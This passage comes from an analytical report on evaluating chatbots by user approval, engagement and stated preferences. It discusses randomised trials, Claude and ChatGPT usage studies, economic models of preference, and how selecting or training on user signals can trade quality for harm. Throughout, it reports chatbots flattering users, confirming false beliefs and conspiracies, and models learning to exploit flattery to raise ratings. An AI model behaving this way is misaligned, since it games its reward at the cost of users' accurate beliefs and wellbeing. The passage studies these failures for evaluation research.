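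Averages can also hide people who react in opposite ways. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Noise in the ratings would put some people in that group by chance. Comparing randomly assigned versions gives better evidence, and suggests that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

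The study detected no resulting harm to people's wellbeing. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow rule out a large average effect in either direction. People did feel a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month too. According to *Who's in Charge?*, a second trial, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also found no discernible lasting benefit from sustained conversations with AI.

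### Approval of risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar conflict in real use. The study used Claude models to flag conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgement in place of her own, or let the AI make decisions that should reflect her own values. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, it found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076%. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer.

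The findings about approval come from a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The same pattern held within each subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

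Users gave lower ratings when they could see the harm. The researchers separately identified conversations with signs of actual harm, such as one in which a user had sent a message the AI wrote for her and then said "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up was well below average when the harm concerned the user's actions or moral judgements, but still above average when the user had adopted a false belief. Most such users in the larger sample kept believing what the AI had confirmed, including elaborate conspiracy theories, so they saw no reason to complain.

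That contrast is the most useful result for an evaluator, but it is partly built into the method. The classifiers often relied on the user's regret to identify harm to actions or judgements, and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings. A user who sent a bad message and never learned that it had hurt someone would not appear in this group. The group for moral judgements is also probably small, since the researchers found no such cases in their sample of 1.5 million.

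The higher ratings have weaknesses too. They come only from users who chose to rate, and each applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of the good answers despite a bad one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. An AI classifier assigned the labels, which describe only a potential for harm. Its severity ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The user ratings show that people don't reliably rate risky conversations lower, but not that they prefer them.

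### Long conversations and heavy users

A related question is whether the people who use a chatbot most also benefit most. The most alarming evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. All 19 had shown signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide. An AI model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. After a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

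It is tempting to read this as evidence that romance keeps people talking, but the calculation can't show that. It compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation, and for those

messages remaining = total length × (1 − relative position)

At the same relative position in a conversation, a message with more messages after it comes from a longer conversation. For example, a message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. The finding is therefore that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations. Romance may have prolonged those conversations, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and declared their love. Moore and colleagues accept that causation could run in either direction.

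The researchers also chose participants because something had gone wrong, recruiting many through a support group, so the study can't show how common such cases are. In a check of 560 labels, the AI's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The logs do show that very high engagement can accompany serious harm. A company that ranked models by conversation length would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

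Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied a much broader group of users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed the emotional signs the researchers looked for, such as seeking support or expressing affection. A small minority showed them in more than half of their conversations.

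The two groups also ran a trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants decided for themselves how long to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum.

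Critics of engagement usually cite Fang and colleagues' finding that people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended the month-long study lonelier, socialised less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for where each person had started on these measures, but that doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness. To test whether heavier use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by giving some people a lower daily limit.

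The randomised part of the trial doesn't suggest that everything that raises engagement is harmful. Average use was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Among people with the same amount of use, both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group, although this advantage faded among heavier users.

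Random assignment doesn't fully protect even this comparison, because the voice itself changed how long people talked. Someone who spends six minutes a day typing may be unusually keen, while six minutes is ordinary for someone with the engaging voice, so comparing the two at equal use may mean comparing different kinds of people. Participants overall became slightly less lonely over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was the reason.

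Heavy users have a disproportionate effect on engagement scores. If 90 people use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and 10 people use it for 30, those 10 account for 40% of the total time. A company that selects models by total time gives each of them six times the weight of a lighter user. If heavy use is a symptom of loneliness, the company is giving the most weight to the people whose use is least likely to mean they are doing well.

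### When approval becomes a training target

These effects would matter more if training on users' approval amplified them. In 2024, Williams and colleagues studied models optimised for feedback from simulated users. Phang and colleagues cite this work as emerging evidence that an AI can exploit social cues to get better ratings, for example by flattering or mirroring the user. Experiments with simulated users can show that a model is able to learn such tactics, but not how often real people would reward them. Meta's experiment with heart reactions and the withdrawn GPT-4o update are closer to practice because both involved real users' reactions.

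*Who's in Charge?* includes a more recent test of whether a reward model favours risky answers, as users appear to. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of risky answers among those selected barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model had favoured them.

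This result is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings, since the reward model did not push the chatbot toward risky answers. It is also a little disappointing, because one might have expected a model trained to reward honesty and harmlessness to push it away from them. The AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, and the researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. The prompts were also artificial, so the test doesn't show what would happen across ordinary conversations.

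### What the studies have in common

The studies differ in what researchers controlled and in how they judged whether users were better off:

| Study | Assigned at random | What users favoured | Outcome for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement or criticism | Agreement | Less willing to repair a conflict, minutes later |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Moderate warmth, less so over time | More attachment, no change in wellbeing after four weeks |
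| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, topic | Voice, judged by time spent | Mixed, with no clear harm from voice |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Nothing | Conversations with a potential for harm | Mostly unknown |
| Moore and colleagues | Nothing | Romance, if length counts as preference | Severe harm, which was the reason for inclusion |

All the evidence of severe harm comes from studies without random assignment, so nobody has yet measured how much of that harm the chatbots caused. The experiments found small effects or none on wellbeing, but an experiment with 2,000 ordinary adults would probably miss a severe harm that affects one user in 10,000, and no ethics board would let researchers try to cause one.

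The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people can rate an answer more highly, trust its author more and plan to return, even when the answer makes them less likely to do something most observers think they should. People can also keep wanting a chatbot they enjoy less. Neither finding implies that popular answers are usually bad for users. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which agreement was likely to be a mistake or at least debatable, and participants in Kirk's trial discussed personal matters or politics, not practical tasks.

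Most chatbot use is unlike the tenant's. In the December sample of Claude conversations, software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but the tenant can't easily find out whether her neighbour deserved to be shouted at. Approval is likely to be a better guide when users can check the answer quickly and easily, though Arena's finding that popularity and accuracy are only weakly related suggests that people don't always check.

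A single approval rate mixes these cases. Suppose 95 of every 100 conversations are about tasks that users can check and 5 are about personal conflicts. With a new model, approval of the checkable tasks falls from 80% to 79% because the model makes more mistakes, and approval of the personal conversations rises from 70% to 95% because it always takes the user's side. Overall approval rises from 79.5% to 79.8%, even though the new model is worse at the checkable tasks and more sycophantic in the personal conversations. Reporting the two kinds of conversation separately would show the drop in approval of the checkable tasks and give the evaluator a reason to investigate the rise in the personal ones.

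### Who decides what is good for the user?

Researchers who call a preference harmful may simply disagree with the user about what is good for her. Someone who has just had a painful argument may want support first and advice later, and she may have good reasons not to apologise to a person who treats her badly. Few would call it a mistake to spend time on films and games that don't improve one's score on a wellbeing scale. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings might reflect a "robust human desire to defer", and that letting someone else decide can be reasonable.

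This objection is strongest against the live chats about real conflicts and the trial of relationship-seeking AI. In the live chats, willingness to repair a relationship counted as good regardless of what the other person had done. In the trial, the warm versions did no measurable harm and were still slightly more engaging at the end. If a user knows that a friendly chatbot won't make her less lonely and wants it anyway, it is hard to say why a developer should refuse her.

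Some of the evidence, however, relies on users' own standards. Participants in Kirk's trial found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, and Claude's users regretted messages they had sent. In both cases users' later views conflict with their earlier ones, so a developer who acts on the earlier views isn't simply respecting users' wishes. It is harder to say which view should count, and economists have built formal models of such inconsistent preferences.

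Later regret can't be the only test, because it depends on the user discovering the mistake. The Claude users who came to believe in a conspiracy mostly did not regret it and gave good ratings. Researchers can still see a problem there without overruling anyone's values. Someone who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her wants a true answer, so a chatbot that confirms a false suspicion has failed her even if she clicks thumbs-up.

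## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour, or must users be asked?

When a chatbot agrees with a user who suspects her neighbours, she clicks thumbs-up, keeps talking and comes back the next day. An evaluator who says the chatbot failed her is assuming that she wants the truth more than agreement, which the log doesn't establish. The evaluator can try to infer what she wants from her behaviour, or can ask her. Either method relies on assumptions about how people choose or how they answer questions, and these are safer in some situations than in others.

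### The case for watching what people do

Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from their choices rather than by asking them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) trace revealed preference theory to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The theory turns a record of prices and choices into a utility function, which ranks options by how much a person wants them. It requires only that people choose consistently. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* gives the basic rule that someone who chose x when y was available can't choose y on another occasion when x is available too.

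Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for one assistant when a rival costs $10. Her choice shows that the first is worth at least $10 a month more to her than the second. Because the choice costs her money, she has more reason to think about it than about a survey answer. The company also has a record of every customer's choice, but survey answers from only a few. And the wording of a survey question can't affect the result.

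Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of preferences than others. Cancelling a subscription takes some thought, but sending one more message takes a few seconds. A product's design can also influence choices as much as a question's wording influences answers. In American retirement plans, about 50% of new employees were saving after a year if they had to tick a box to join, 70% if their employer made them choose, and 90% if their employer enrolled them unless they objected. All three rates come from decisions about real money, so the decisions alone can't show which rate is closest to what employees want. Being the default probably gives a chatbot model a similar advantage over the others in the menu.

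### Where choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues point out that economists nearly always also assume that revealed preferences represent a person's true interests. Most objections are to this assumption.

People choose according to their beliefs as well as their wants. A tenant who picks a draft letter that misstates the law wants a letter that works and believes this one will. Her choices are also limited to what is available. If she picks one of two poor drafts, or uses the only chatbot her employer pays for, that is weak evidence that she likes it. She may also keep using a product out of habit when she would no longer choose it, or keep talking to a chatbot at 2 a.m. through poor self-control when she meant to be asleep.

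Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, took up the problem in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In one of his examples, a guest leaves the last apple on the table because other people are there, but would take one if there were two. By the basic consistency rule, her choices conflict, since she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, but they make sense to anyone who knows about table manners. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Chatbot users may likewise write "thanks" out of politeness, even when they aren't satisfied.

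### One behaviour, two explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this objection. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function describes what she wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes:

planner(wants) = behaviour

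An observer sees only the right-hand side. For a user who talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m., at least two explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep talking | Does what she wants | Talks until 2 a.m. |
| To go to sleep | Can't stop when she wants to | Talks until 2 a.m. |

Under the theorem, for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

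Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not settle such ties if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the user wants exactly what she does at every moment, or that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. An observer can also reverse any sensible explanation, so that the user wants the opposite and always acts against her wants. The reversed version fits her behaviour equally well and is hardly any longer.

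A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to describe many particular biases, such as the way an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd explanations, though they don't prove this part.

No evaluator would believe that the user hates everything she does, but her behaviour can't rule it out. Rejecting it takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they act. People judge each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. The practical difficulty is that both rows of the table are believable, and more logs of the same kind won't show which is right.

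Vote rankings contain an assumption of this sort. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that voters usually pick the answer they value more and otherwise make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that inference that assumes random errors can go wrong when people's mistakes are systematic. For example, if voters regularly overrate confident answers, the model counts confidence as quality.

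Asking users doesn't entirely avoid the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, because an answer is also a kind of behaviour. If a user says she meant to go to bed at eleven, an evaluator who believes her assumes that she remembers her intention and reports it honestly. That is usually easier to accept than the assumption that people still using a model at 2 a.m. are doing what they want.

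### When a longer session is worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied what happens when a company assumes that users' behaviour shows what they want. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope someone will take the bowl away.

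Session length can mislead even when users have perfect self-control. Suppose each turn with a chatbot takes time that the user values at 0.4 units. One chatbot's replies are worth 2 units each and hold her for 3 turns on average, while another's are worth 0.5 and hold her for 10. The total values are

3 × (2 − 0.4) = 4.8

10 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1

She engages with the second chatbot more than three times as much as the first, but the first is worth nearly five times as much to her. She isn't making a mistake with either, since every turn benefits her on balance.

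Kleinberg and colleagues then divide the user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting. The considered self decides whether to visit in the first place, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self loses interest. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a reply to the considered self, for as long as she is interested.
- W is the value of the time that each reply takes.
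- q is the chance, after each reply, that the considered self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a reply tempts the impulsive self to continue.

The expected results for a user who visits are

length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the replies she wanted. The second covers those she reads after she would rather have stopped, which cost her time and give her nothing. If the total value would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

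| Chatbot | q | p | Replies per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Holds her interest longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| More tempting | 2/3 | 0.8 | 7 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 2/3 | 6/7 | 9 | 0 |

In an A/B test on session length, the second and third chatbots would score equally and the fourth would score higher. If the company made the fourth any more tempting, the user would stop coming, so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

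In the model, engagement is a good guide if no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length then leaves users only slightly worse off than the design that is best for them. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v stays within 0.1 of 3, and that design keeps users for 5 replies. Their bound then limits the loss to about 1.3 units out of roughly 10. But a company can't check these conditions from session lengths alone.

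The researchers had feeds of posts and videos in mind, where the next item appears by itself. A chatbot user normally has to type something, which gives her considered self a chance to stop. If the chatbot ends each answer with an offer she can accept by typing "yes", she is less likely to stop. The model also rests on the judgement that only the considered self's wants are the user's own. That is reasonable for someone who stayed up later than she meant to, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an unplanned conversation.

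Data on how many people visit can help distinguish the second chatbot from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking this because users with better things to do will be the first to avoid a product that wastes their time. This assumes that people visit deliberately, which the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots gives some reason to doubt, since people can go on wanting something they enjoy less.

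Another option is to ask users how long they meant to stay. If they wanted 3 replies on average and read 7, the extra 4 imply that p is 0.8. A company can also survey users about their satisfaction and compare the answers with session lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the model implies that the content is valuable but hard to stop using.

### What can go wrong with asking

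Users' answers to questions about their preferences depend on how the evaluator asks, and sometimes users have no settled opinion to report. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. In another experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. In a third, some participants changed their minds about a problem in rational choice after researchers argued for one answer.

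The format of a question also affects the answers. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a five-point scale, 75% then rated it conscious or somewhat conscious. But when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants mostly wrote about the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how quickly it replied.

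The two questions aren't equivalent, since someone might think a chatbot is conscious without naming that as a reason it seemed human. The AI program that sorted the comments was also only moderately accurate. Even so, the gap is so large that the 75% is probably due in large part to the scale, which presented the idea to people. A survey question such as "Was the assistant empathetic?" could similarly record an opinion that users formed while reading it.

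Each way of asking users has a different weakness. A rating or vote right after an answer relies little on memory, but the user doesn't yet know how things turned out. If asked a week later, she may have forgotten which parts of a letter the chatbot wrote, though showing her the conversation again would help. An interviewer can find out why she came back and notice if she misunderstood a question, but interviews are slow, and people may invent a sensible reason for something they did without thinking. Low response rates affect all of these methods, and people who agree to a long interview are probably the least typical.

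Asking about willingness to pay makes users weigh an answer against money. In one common procedure, the user names the highest price she would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing. Suppose a subscription is worth $3 a week to her. If she names $1 and the draw is $2, she misses a good deal. If she names $5 and the draw is $4, she overpays. So her best strategy is to name $3. The incentive to name her true value disappears if the purchase is hypothetical, as it often is in research.

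### Studies that watched and asked

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence from the same people. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated chatbots for an earlier dataset in 2023. In 2025, each talked to four versions of Llama side by side, without knowing which was which: the original model, one trained on everyone's earlier ratings, one tailored to the participant's own ratings, and one given a written description of the participant.

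After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models, rated them out of 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers also recorded which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each.

Participants' favourite model was the same by rating and by willingness to pay 72.3% of the time. Their favourites by stated and behavioural measures matched only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for two unrelated measures. The two kinds of measure agreed more closely when averaged across participants, who wrote more to the individually tailored model and also put it first on every stated measure. But although participants rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher than the original, their behaviour didn't distinguish between the two.

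Behaviour may be a better guide to preferences than this study suggests. Participants had to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, so they couldn't abandon a bad one. Some may have written more to a model because it kept misunderstanding them. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone would have come back, which is the behaviour companies care about most. Participants' answers weren't perfectly consistent either, as the ratings and rankings they gave the same conversations in the same sitting produced the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

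Asking participants for ratings also didn't filter out flattery. An AI grader scored the models' replies for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length and other traits. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply also multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by 1.57. Ratings given right after a conversation can therefore have some of the same faults as clicks.

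People's general statements were more stable. When the researchers showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but they could also edit the text, and fewer than half did. A developer could therefore ask users once about their general wishes, such as whether they want the chatbot to correct them, and use the answers to judge later conversations.

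Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that behavioural measures can disagree with each other. In their first experiment, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot. In the second, 2,400 people in six countries talked to more and less humanlike versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, used informal language, varied its speed, and showed more warmth and empathy.

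People sent more messages to the humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. They then played a game in which they could keep 100 points, worth real money, or entrust some to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Participants sent almost identical amounts to the two versions. An evaluator who only counted messages would conclude that users responded well to the humanlike design, and would miss that the game showed no gain in trust.

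The averages also hid differences between countries. In Brazil, more humanlike versions made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to say they trusted it. In Japan, a version with humanlike design but little warmth reduced both. These results are only suggestive, with about 100 people per version in each country, and the chatbot, GPT-4o, is now outdated. But they are a reason not to assume that a preference most people state in a survey will hold for every group that uses the product.

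The clearest comparison of engagement with stated preferences comes from social media. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed these posts together and asked the user about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

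Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak but acceptable guide to what people said they wanted overall, but a misleading one for politics. The company would have had to ask users about political posts separately to discover this.

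Milli, Carroll and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's timeline, mainly because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for can therefore harm others, or a public that needs to hear opposing views. Each user had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a wider choice might change the result. Answering questions about twenty posts in a row may also have tired some participants.

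### Calibrating behaviour with a trusted signal

Few users will answer twenty questions, so companies may prefer to ask a few and infer the rest. One way is to survey a small random sample and use the answers to correct predictions from behaviour. Suppose a program that reads the logs predicts that 78% of model A's users and 72% of model B's are satisfied. In the sample, it overestimates satisfaction by 12 points for A and by 1 point for B. The corrected figures are 66% and 71%, so B scores higher. This works only if the people who respond are similar to those who don't.

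Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method for Twitter that infers what users value without a survey. It starts from an "anchor", a signal whose meaning the company trusts. They chose the "See less often" button on notifications, assuming that nobody clicks it on something they value. They then used the anchor to estimate how far to trust users' other behaviour as evidence of value.

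A simplified version for a chatbot works like this. Suppose users value half of all answers and press a "this was no use" button on 2% of them. If nobody presses it on an answer they value, all the presses fall on the other half, so users press it on 4% of unvalued answers. The company can then estimate what another behaviour means from how often the button accompanies it:

share of answers not valued = rate of button presses / 4%

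If users press the button on 1% of the answers they copy, about 75% of copied answers are valuable to them. If they press it on 3% of the answers in very long sessions, only 25% of those answers are valuable. Copying would then count in a model's favour and a long session against it, although the company never decided this in advance.

The calculation assumes that dissatisfied users are equally likely to press the button whatever else they do. This was false on Twitter, where people often opened a notification to see what it was before clicking "See less often". When the researchers ignored the connection between these two actions, they estimated that a user who clicked on a notification had only a 32% chance of valuing it, below the 50% they had assumed for notifications in general. When they included the connection in their model, the estimate rose to 65%. In the chatbot example, people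 in long sessions may press the button more often because they have more time to notice it.

The full method allows for such connections but needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the user did.
- It doesn't influence the other behaviours. For this reason it should usually be the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once a user has given it, it means the same thing whatever she did before.

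The company also has to know how often people take actions such as opening a notification, both when they value it and when they don't. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They made the strong assumption that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and they call this part of the method a rough heuristic.

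Their evidence that the method worked is also limited. The estimates came out in a sensible order, with replies counting for more than clicks, but the researchers didn't report whether the results matched what users said in surveys, though they recommend that check.

Choosing the anchor is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but this one is explicit and the company can test it. Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a post or end a conversation. Hearts on a chatbot's farewells would be a poor anchor for a similar reason. A complaint about an error in an answer is better, but it can calibrate only the faults that users notice.

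### When to infer and when to ask

It is safest to infer preferences from behaviour when users know what they are choosing, have real alternatives and face the consequences of a mistake. A programmer who keeps a function after testing it meets these conditions reasonably well, and so did the developers who moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 at nearly the same price. A survey could help explain such choices, but it would be unlikely to show that the users preferred the alternative.

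Random assignment makes inference safer still, except when one model is more tempting or more flattering than the other.

Evaluators have to ask users when the same behaviour could mean opposite things and no other record shows which, as with some long sessions. "Did you stay longer than you meant to?" is then a better question than "Were you satisfied?", because the doubt is about whether the user wanted to stay that long. Evaluators also have to ask about options a product doesn't offer, since users can't choose them, and about what happened after the user closed the app.

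Users would rather be asked. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had participants rate different ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods based on ratings or stated wishes averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Companies therefore have a reason to ask users when either approach would give equally good evidence.

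If an evaluator asked the user who suspects her neighbours about the chatbot's last answer, she would probably give it another thumbs-up. It would be more useful to ask her, before she suspects anyone, whether she wants the chatbot to tell her when the evidence contradicts her. If she says yes, the evaluator knows which standard to apply, and someone other than the user has to check whether the chatbot met it.

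## Ranking criterion, release condition or diagnostic

Evaluators can check a chatbot's answers in a few hundred conversations, but not in millions. Developers therefore have to decide which decisions they can base on user signals without checking the answers. Some evaluators rank models by these signals, some combine them with other measures, and some use them only to find faults.

### Who holds which view

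Companies build chatbots for people to use, which is a reason to give users a say in evaluating them, but not the only say. Arena defends its leaderboards by calling human preference a critical part of evaluating systems meant for human use, and it welcomes pre-release testing that helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. A ranking by fixed tests would instead reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the tests. Users are the right people to choose the best chatbot, but they can't tell just from using it whether it is safe.

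Arena no longer relies on preference alone. It offers a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. When it introduced AutoEval, it acknowledged that no single metric can measure the quality of an answer to a coding request. The code has to be correct and well built, and the finished program has to look good and be pleasant to use.

Fewer people argue for using the signals only to find problems. Plano comes close, since it uses signs of satisfaction to pick out sessions and not to score them. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) quotes a remark by Jeff Bezos that supports this approach: when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is usually measuring the wrong thing. A developer that followed this strictly would read complaints without counting them. But if two models passed every test, it would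 have to choose between them by its own taste, without user signals.

### What choosing the best of ten gains

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models and releases the one with the best result on a user signal, such as the win rate in an A/B test. Compared with an average candidate, the expected gain in quality is

gain = r × c(N)

Here r is the correlation between the signal and true quality across candidates, and c(N) is the average maximum from the earlier calculation of luck on Arena. For ten candidates c(N) is 1.54, so an illustrative r of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations of quality. With a hundred candidates the gain would be 0.75.

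If the share of letters without errors has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the candidates, the developer gains about 0.9 points. This gain is worth having, but the chosen model still has a 32% chance of being worse than the average candidate.

The same formula applies to anything else correlated with the signal. If flattery wins votes, the signal might also have a correlation of 0.3 with a harm, such as endorsing users' bad plans. Selecting on the signal then raises that harm by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much a standard deviation of each matters. The risk of an extreme result grows faster than the average does. About 7% of all candidates have a harm more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, but the chosen one has a 14% chance of being that harmful.

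These results assume that the signal, quality and harm are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality and harm rise linearly with the signal, even at its highest values.

One way to weaken the correlation between votes and harm is to have someone other than the user vote. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. A stranger has less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user. If strangers' votes had a correlation of 0.25 with quality and 0.1 with harm, using them to choose from ten candidates would gain 0.38 standard deviations of quality and add only 0.15 of harm. But the correlation with quality might fall further for personal requests, because a stranger doesn't know details such as when the tenant's boiler broke down.

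### Why training can do worse

When a developer chooses among finished models, it can only pick from signals that ordinary variation has produced. The best of ten is usually one or two standard deviations above average. Training can push the signal much further, where nobody has checked that the line is still straight. Suppose quality actually follows a slight curve:

quality = 0.3 × s − 0.04 × s²

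Here s is the signal, in standard deviations above average. At 1.54, the curve gives a quality of 0.37 and the straight line gives 0.46, a difference that would be hard to detect with ten candidates. If training raises the signal to 10, the straight line predicts a gain of 3, while the curve predicts a loss of 1.

Training can also change what the signal means, because the model learns whatever raises the reward most easily, including flattery. Lambert thinks OpenAI's thumbs reward was probably too easy to exploit this way. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. Meta's experiment with hearts and its failed V12 character model fit that pattern, though "always" is too strong because developers can limit a reward's weight.

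### A composite, a minimum standard or a veto

A developer with a separate test for the harm can use it in two ways. A weighted composite subtracts the measured harm from the user signal, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest total. A minimum standard, which is a release condition, removes the candidates that do worst on the test, and the developer picks the one with the best user signal from the rest. With the same ten candidates, and assuming that the test measures the harm perfectly and that quality and harm are otherwise unrelated, the expected results in standard deviations are:

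| How the developer chooses | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| User signal alone | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| User signal minus harm, with equal weights | +0.39 | −0.91 |
| Remove the five most harmful, then use the signal | +0.36 | −0.60 |

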